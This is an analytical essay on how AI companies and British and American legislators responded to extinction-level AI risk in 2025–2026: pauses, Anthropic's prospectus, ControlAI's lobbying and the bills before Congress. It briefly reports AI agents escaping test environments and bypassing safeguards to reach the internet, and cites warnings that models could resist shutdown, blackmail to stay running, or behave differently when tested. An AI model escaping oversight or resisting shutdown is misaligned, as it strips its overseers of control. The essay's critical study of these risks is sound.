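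In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he meant destabilised societies and severe misuse as well as existential threats, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. Two months later OpenAI declared that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without robust ways to align and control it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. No such system existed, so the commitment did not restrict anything OpenAI was deploying at the time.

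### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) thought the essay was more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. Quartz considered the essay partly a positioning statement, and highlighted that Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

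About four weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would overtake it.

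Anthropic's argument against pausing alone may well be right. If a rival will build the same model three months later with weaker safeguards, a pause delays the model by only three months and may leave the world worse off. But the argument depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, which Anthropic is badly placed to judge, and on the rivals not slowing down in response. It also means that when the race is closest, and Anthropic is most tempted to cut corners, the company is released from its promise to pause.

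Anthropic was stricter in practice that spring than its new policy required. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. By his account, then, this was one of the year's biggest sacrifices for safety. But withholding a model from the public mainly prevents misuse and does little to stop a model from escaping the company's own computers.

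### The pauses after AI agents reached outside systems

From July 2026, leading developers disclosed a series of incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments, sometimes into other organisations' computers, according to *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* in the Hindustan Times. Anthropic wrote in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation.

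OpenAI has said only that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". It has been more specific about the security work that followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security. Outsiders have to take both companies' word for most of this. OpenAI later complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and those laboratories presumably have the same problem with OpenAI.

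A company whose software breaks into other people's computers also has ordinary reasons to stop and fix it, including lawsuits and angry customers. The pauses show that both developers will slow down somewhat after a visible failure, but they are weaker evidence of how either company weighs a disaster that hasn't begun.

On 12 September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. He argued that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what agents might do beyond their assigned task. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could build persistent networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a catastrophe would still fall far short of extinction. He thought even an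 extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with other governments, including China's.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The second step is harder because competitors that agree to slow down together may break the law unless governments help. The American and Chinese governments were unenthusiastic. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

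Ten days after Amodei, its chief executive, published his essay calling for a slowdown, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. This didn't contradict the essay, since he had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. But Anthropic's release schedule showed no visible sign of a slowdown.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 and a public version on 26 October. In the public version, it warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

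Anthropic's IPO filing also addressed loss of control, warning that its models might "resist shutdown" or resort to something like blackmail to stay in operation. Models that help build their successors might pass on flaws that are hard to detect, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also conceded that models may know when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can show. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* adds that Anthropic was describing advanced future systems and did not claim that Claude behaves this way now.

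In its S-1, Anthropic attributed concerns about existential risk to people "both within our organization" and outside it, including regulators and other researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. On the four levels of uptake, the wording falls between mention and endorsement, because Anthropic told investors that some of its own people are worried but not how likely the company thinks the outcome is.

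Investors can sue over a false or misleading prospectus, which makes it a different kind of evidence from an essay. That also gives lawyers a reason to list every conceivable danger, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a long and varied list of risks. This doesn't fully explain Anthropic's warning, since few if any companies have told investors that their product might cause human extinction. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, needed only about 38 of 277 pages for its risk factors, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. But Anthropic could hardly have left the subject out, because after a disaster an investor's lawyer would have quoted Amodei's essays and asked why the prospectus didn't mention the danger. The warning may therefore be more a legal consequence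 of his earlier statements than separate evidence of belief.

Extinction is also an odd risk to warn shareholders about because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone. Investors are affected by smaller disasters, after which courts and regulators still function, and Anthropic wrote mostly about the consequences of those. It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that an accident at another company could damage its own business.

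The prospectus is stronger evidence about Anthropic's decisions, because false statements about decisions are easier to prove. Anthropic disclosed that it had recently delayed the first stage of a new model's training by more than a month to protect the model from theft, and warned that such measures could slow it relative to competitors. It also described rapid, overlapping releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It had agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX on computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz puts all such commitments at roughly $800 billion. A company with bills this large will find it very hard to afford a long pause, whatever its leaders believe about the risk.

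Anthropic gave investors no figure for its spending on safety research. In September, according to Wang and Soni, it had estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research computing. That looks low next to the 25 per cent chance of disaster that Amodei gives, and Anthropic can change the share by itself, unlike the pace of the whole industry. The figure is among the better evidence of discounting at a company that publicly takes the risk seriously. But it is based on a single week in July, and safety research may be limited more by a shortage of good ideas or skilled people than by computing, in which case doubling the share would achieve little.

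### The announcements of 30 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Eleven days later Amodei published a second essay on pacing and announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. He stressed that no particular incident had prompted the delay. It is therefore better evidence of concern about future models than the summer's pauses, which followed visible failures.

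Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at the close, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay.

Anthropic's CEO announced two other measures. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Safety and security research would be exempt. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches describes this pause more narrowly,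 as a hold on some newer models until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

The sharpest criticism of the delay, made by the same blog, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, but finished on 29 October, before the training run was due to begin. The best evidence outsiders have that the delay happened is probably the prospectus, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. The permanent evaluators that Amodei proposed in September could check both, if they have full access and are free to publish what they find.

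Amodei also asked for binding rules. He wanted the government or licensed testers to examine frontier models, and the law to block any model that passed a danger threshold without matching safeguards. He proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Six weeks earlier, Politico had reported on a milder draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. Tech Trenches reports that under this bill only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic policy official soon promised to change that provision, and in the November essay Amodei wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed.

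The blog treats the draft bill as a better guide than the essay to what Anthropic wants, which is reasonable, because a company usually asks legislators for rules it expects to follow. But the draft, though weaker than the essay, still went beyond anything Congress has passed. It would have created a federal power to halt a model, which American law doesn't currently provide.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its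 future.

They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress eight days earlier, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, but it doesn't show whether a model would resist correction. OpenAI therefore wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

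OpenAI also decided to publish its perplexity scores over time, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes as commercially sensitive. Publishing them gives competitors some useful information, though outsiders would need access to the models to confirm the scores. The proposed limit did not constrain OpenAI, because the company attached no number, date or enforcement body to it. OpenAI had suggested a cap on capability growth in May 2023, and three and a half years later it still had not said where a cap should be.

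### How companies write about safety

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results for each company, finishing in July 2025. They analysed the documents using critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that looks for how language gives some people authority and leaves others out.

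De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, their users and governments, but rarely made clear who would be accountable for harm after it happened. The companies supported some regulation, though Anthropic wanted it "as surgical as possible" and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. All three presented safety as something a company learns by releasing and improving products, which makes failures sound like a normal part of the process. They also compared AI with nuclear power stations and aircraft. De and colleagues think such language makes the companies seem like the natural choice to manage the danger.

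De and colleagues searched for words such as "responsibility", so responsibility was likely to be a prominent theme, and they didn't compare the documents with what the companies did. Their corpus also predates the pauses of 2026. But the gap they found in accountability is probably real. When Anthropic wrote for investors, who need to know who pays, it discussed lawsuits, unsettled liability and the limits of insurance at length.

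### Is talk of extinction good for business?

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, argues that extinction talk serves the AI industry's interests. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who decided in December 1953 to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do better by drawing attention to a future disaster, so that present harms look small, and by implying that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them.

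His evidence is mainly about timing. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the European AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Some executives then called for a moratorium, but none of them observed it. Earlier government documents on AI risk had not mentioned the collapse of society, but by September Ursula von der Leyen was quoting the extinction statement. Moments after quoting it she praised voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken the Act.

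AlgorithmWatch's longer position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, adds a motive. Müller and Spielkamp write that extinction is a convenient risk because it doesn't threaten returns, since profits continue if people can control AI and nobody will be left to lose money if they can't. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to the attention and money that extinction receives at the expense of people whom AI systems harm now.

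Kayser-Bril's timeline is suggestive but leaves out a lot. Researchers were making the argument decades before there was an AI industry to profit from it. He attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a nonprofit organised it. Companies could still have amplified an existing idea because it suited them. Historians know what tobacco executives intended because they have the companies' own papers, and Kayser-Bril has no comparable evidence for AI. He thinks executives are more likely to have noticed a useful story than to have met in secret to agree on one.

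If the companies were trying to escape regulation, they only partly succeeded, since the AI Act still became law, with fines for developers of the most capable models. They might have faced stricter rules on discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction, but the timeline can't show that. De and colleagues also found companies discussing bias and misinformation alongside bioweapons and existential threats, which counts against the idea that they raised extinction to distract people from those problems.

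The claim that extinction doesn't threaten returns has also become less plausible. An AI system that could permanently escape human control would probably cause smaller accidents first, and those are expensive. After the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to take engineers off its products to work on security, and Anthropic told investors that it might not be able to insure itself.

Warning of extinction probably doesn't benefit every AI company, since Meta and Nvidia would presumably do it too if it did. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked Amodei for wanting to restrict chip exports to China. Different commercial interests could explain this. Nvidia sells chips, so it loses if developers slow down or governments limit exports, whereas a company already at the frontier may gain from rules that a newcomer can't afford to follow.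 Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some people in the industry see Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to shut out the competition. His proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare most small companies but burden one that was about to catch up.

Amodei says that safety helps his business. In the November essay, he writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence by building frontier models. A warning can be both sincere and profitable, so evidence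 that it is profitable doesn't settle whether the company believes it.

The companies' sacrifices are better evidence, but they aren't conclusive either. A company that only wanted a reputation for caution would choose sacrifices that were visible, modest and hard to check, and the six-week delay fits that description well. Holding back Mythos for four months fits it less well, because Amodei didn't claim credit for the sacrifice until months later. When CBS News put the charge of "safety theater" to him in November 2025, in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he replied that people could already verify some of Anthropic's claims and that others would depend on the future.

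Employees' warnings are the hardest to explain as purely commercial. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the deceptive version of Claude in 2023, now puts the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a similar warning. Someone who leaves a company just before an enormous share offering has little to gain from advertising its products. This is good evidence that some people who build these systems are frightened, but their employers may still make much the same decisions as a less frightened competitor would.

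People who take superintelligence seriously also disagree about what they should prevent. Lotz describes reports that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Altman and Brockman said they strongly disagreed with any gradual handover of control.

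## Legislatures: briefings, bills and the alarm of September 2026

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was asking for binding rules on frontier AI. British legislators had been hearing a similar request for two years, mostly from campaigners who met them privately.

### One adviser's 140 briefings

ControlAI, an advocacy organisation, wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, one of its advisers, describes how British parliamentarians reacted when she put the extinction argument to them in person. She gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and only their staff attended the other 14. Members of the House of Commons made up 42 per cent of the sample and the House of Lords 35 per cent. The rest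 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

She asked each of them to sign a short statement. When she first showed it to several staffers and MPs, they all told her nobody would sign a text with the word "extinction" in it. At times she believed them, but she kept the word, and by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

The staffers were wrong, though the statement's wording made it easier to prove them wrong. It opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which a signatory can accept as fact without sharing their view. The signatories themselves say only that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A Labour MP could sign this just to hold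 a Labour government to its word. The statement doesn't propose a ban, set a deadline or describe what the regulation should require. On the four levels of uptake, a signature counts as a mention of extinction and an endorsement of a vaguer risk to security, made by an individual rather than by Parliament.

Some of the earlier silence in Parliament was probably due to ignorance rather than a considered judgment that the argument is weak. García Martínez also found that many legislators were surprised to learn that nobody programs AI systems to deceive their users or resist shutdown, and that engineers don't know how to prevent it. Party made less difference than she had expected, and less than a background in computing or an interest in problems such as climate change that countries must solve together. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through to ask what he or she could do about the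 risk, since one could "go home very aware" and still not know. This person had apparently accepted the risk but felt unable to reduce it.

### Did support really start to spread by itself?

García Martínez reports that the campaign grew in three phases. The first supporters were the hardest to find, because nobody wanted to be alone on the list. From about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, growth was linear, as one would expect if each briefing had a roughly constant chance of producing a signature. After that, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, meetings became easier to get, and more constituents wrote to their MPs. If each supporter brings in others at some rate, the number of new signatures each month should rise with the number of existing ones. ControlAI had been aiming for this, because it wanted legislators to know about the danger and to know that their colleagues did too,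 making it common knowledge.

The published totals fit this story only in part. She lists the hundredth signature among the events of December 2025, and the total on 5 May 2026 was 125. So the campaign gained about seven or eight signatures a month up to December and at most five a month afterwards. The people who were easiest to persuade may have already signed, or the campaigners may have been busy with their additional call for a prohibition on superintelligence. The acceleration may have happened earlier, between 50 and 100 signatures, but nobody outside ControlAI can check this without a dated list.

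Even if recruitment clearly sped up at about the time the fiftieth parliamentarian signed, there would be several possible causes. García Martínez mentions two outside influences, the sexualised deepfakes that had made AI a live political issue and the visible advance of AI. ControlAI's tool for emailing MPs, which grew mainly in the second half of 2025, could also have contributed.

The campaign seems to have changed what members said in the chamber. In December 2025 MPs called for a prohibition during debates and in newspaper articles. In January 2026 members of the Lords raised superintelligence in two debates, one of them specifically about an international moratorium, and repeatedly questioned ministers about the government's plans. A speech in favour of a moratorium commits a member to much more than the original statement did.

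### How large is 125?

The fullest assessment of the campaign is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. They rank it among the fastest and most efficient advocacy campaigns they found in recent British politics and recommend giving ControlAI more money. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and had a chance to comment on the draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism, but their conclusion is roughly what one would expect from people close to the organisation.

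Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The assessment gives this as about 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, which looks too high. The Commons has 650 seats, the Scottish Parliament 129 and the Northern Ireland Assembly 90. The Welsh Senedd had 60 at the time, and the Lords, which has no fixed size, has roughly 800 members. The total is about 1,730, and 125 is 7.2 per cent of that. It is 8.6 per cent of Westminster's membership alone, so the calculation may have included the devolved signatories but left out the devolved seats.

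About 7 per cent of MPs and about 6 per cent of the Lords signed, compared with more than 11 per cent of devolved members. Devolved members have the least say over how Britain regulates AI, and they can endorse a law more freely because they will never have to vote on it.

The assessment's other headline figure is that about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who had not yet signed when ControlAI met them went on to do so. That is impressive for a subject most of them hardly knew, but it describes only people who agreed to a meeting, who were presumably more curious or more worried than those who ignored the invitation. The rate among everyone ControlAI approached would be lower, perhaps much lower. The rate also can't account for all the signatures. Applied to all of the campaign's 160 or so meetings, it yields fewer than 80, so many people must have signed by email or before their meeting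 had properly begun.

The assessors compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The closest in form is Zero Hour, which has won the support of 246 parliamentarians for a climate and nature bill since 2020, or about 45 a year. ControlAI's rate was about twice that when counted from December 2024, as the assessors do, though García Martínez dates her first briefings to September. ControlAI recruited MPs more slowly than the People's Pledge, which persuaded 87 in about a year to call for a referendum on membership of the European Union. The Pledge had a wealthy chairman and a public that already favoured a referendum, whereas ControlAI started with about three parliamentary advisers and no contacts.

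Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law that began in 2005, got much further than ControlAI has, though it asked less of each MP. It persuaded 412 MPs, 64 per cent of the total, to sign an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that takes almost no effort to sign. Around 200,000 people wrote letters for the campaign. After 18 months the government included a climate bill in its programme, and the bill became law in 2008.

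### Who meets ministers

While ControlAI was briefing backbenchers, AI companies were meeting ministers. lgonza and a co-author reviewed official disclosures of ministers' meetings from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 and found at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI. They counted about 8.7 industry voices there for every non-industry voice. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while all non-industry groups combined had 28. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across the whole government, and none at the department.

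These numbers don't quite match, since 314 meetings to 28 is a ratio of about 11 to 1. The assessors may have counted organisations in one place and meetings in another. They caution that the disclosures leave out meetings with special advisers, informal contact and everything MPs do, so the real total is higher. They also note that ministers are supposed to meet the companies they regulate, and that ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, so a comparison of ministerial meetings was bound to make it look small.

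The count also doesn't record what was discussed. A meeting with Google might have been about a new data centre or about loss of control, and some of the companies have themselves warned of extinction. But the count does show that a minister who heard the case for strict rules on superintelligence in 2025 probably heard it in the chamber, from a member ControlAI had briefed, rather than in a meeting at the department.

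### A power to switch off data centres

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of ControlAI, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency". Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

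The amendment defines an emergency as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, a serious loss of national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale. An MP who worried only about hackers could support that definition. A second clause brings in the existential argument by requiring the minister to report on the causes of such emergencies and consider superintelligent AI as one of them. If adopted, the amendment would give the British government a power to stop a model, which none of the summit texts it has signed provides.

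lgonza and the co-author write that with this amendment Parliament considered binding powers over catastrophic AI risk for the first time. But they also report that in early May the Commons had not yet considered it. An MP can table an amendment without anyone else having to vote, so Sobel and his co-sponsors had proposed a duty without Parliament accepting one.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In the United States, the subject reached most legislators much more suddenly. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed that he and others believed this. Another current employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. By the end of the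 week, members of Congress were "frantically seeking answers", according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026).

In his most quoted sentence, Coxon described what developers believe but not why. He gave a brief reason in other posts, quoted in Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, writing that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". But his resignation served mainly as testimony, much like the first sentence of ControlAI's statement. A legislator who believes in the danger because insiders do has reasonable grounds for alarm, but can say little in reply to an insider who disagrees.

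Dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a temporary select committee to deal only with AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". The Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign that they found the matter pressing. The House had four working days left before the November election, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres.

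One Democrat, a ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party on a committee), told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The remark matters because politicians rarely say openly that they have heard the extinction argument and don't believe it, and others may think the same. But the ranking member also supported a select committee, saying it would be "a waste" for staff to spend time learning about AI when a panel could do the work for them. The dismissal sounds more like a quick judgment of Coxon than a conclusion reached by studying the argument.

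### Dismissals from the Pentagon and the president

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected the warnings more bluntly in public. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that he told a defence conference they were little more than a fear of data centres and of change, dressed up in well-written tweets. He thought market competition, industry cooperation and open communication with the government could sufficiently reduce any risks. But Michael was not a neutral judge of warnings from Anthropic's staff. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and his department was moving the last of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

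Donald Trump's position is harder to read. He told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that "we will only encourage superintelligence" and would not rein it in, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Taken literally, this commits him to promoting what people worried about extinction most want to prevent, but "superintelligence" was also his new name for all AI, so he may have meant only that he supports AI in general. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in October he dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces".

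In these remarks Trump talked about growth and beating China, but didn't say whether AI could escape human control. The remarks are good evidence that he would resist a law to slow AI down. We can infer little from them about how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, because he might talk this way if he thought the risk was tiny, or if he thought it was real but considered a Chinese lead worse.

His administration can't easily claim that it lacks the power to act. CNA also reports that in June the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Whatever the reason for that order, it shows that the government could stop a developer without a statute written for the purpose. In September the administration responded with the voluntary White House accord.

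### The bills before Congress

Members had several proposals to choose from that month, and they differed greatly in what they would require:

- Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran wanted developers to build a "kill switch" that a person could activate into any AI system.
- Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.
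- The Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk. One idea was a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).
- Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI.

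Some of this activity began before Coxon posted. Sanders and Casar announced their bill five days earlier, on 3 September, in a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced theirs the same day. The summer's incidents with escaped AI agents were probably a more important cause than Coxon. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties cited those incidents when they asked their leaders to speed up existing bills. Coxon's resignation brought these members more attention and gave many of their colleagues a reason to speak.

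The negotiations between Cruz and Klobuchar are the best test of what the alarm could do, because Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was also involved. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was frustrated, that the parties had no agreement, and that the committee could take up a bill after the election at the earliest. Klobuchar agreed that the committee would not act before the election. Three weeks of intense attention had not been enough to settle the terms of a law. Both senators still wanted one, so the delay doesn't show that either had stopped worrying.

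### What the Sanders and Casar bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further than any law described so far. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and halt advanced AI development until the department had staff and safety rules in place. The Standard reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the same threshold the European Union uses to presume systemic risk. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. Afterwards, developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before release. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

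Sanders is explicit that the reason for the bill is the risk of losing human control. In an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he asked whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". A legislator worried only about misuse would not need a permanent ban on machines that outperform people, so this bill is much harder to explain without the existential argument than California's SB 53 is.

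The bill's central definition would cause trouble in court. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines an AI system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or can easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet that test. Other accounts of the bill give a stricter definition, requiring the system to exceed people in most domains. Under both versions, a system would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

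The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The list covers both misuse and loss of control. Banning precursors makes sense if one believes that superintelligence will be too dangerous to test once it exists, because regulators then have to act on earlier signs. But a test for deception broad enough to catch the dangerous cases might also catch a chatbot that bluffs in a card game.

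Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thought the "most likely outcome" of the present course was an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, shares the worry and credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach".

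The bill combines a duty with a very large cost and gives loss of control as the reason. Congress has not passed it. The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee in September and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Sanders and Casar knew it had almost no chance in a Republican Congress, so they could write the strongest version without worrying about having to run the new department. They did take some political risk, since technology investors had been raising up to $200 million to defeat politicians they considered hostile to AI, according to García Martínez. The sponsors have clearly endorsed the argument in their own names and have asked Congress to go two levels further.

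### The midterm elections and Sanders's speech

The Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to Giella (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

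Sanders reads these results as a message to Congress about AI in general, but they are weak evidence of concern about extinction. People can oppose a data centre because of noise or expected increases in their electricity bills, and the exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question. A new member elected by such voters has good reason to restrict data centres, but less to spend her first months on superintelligence.

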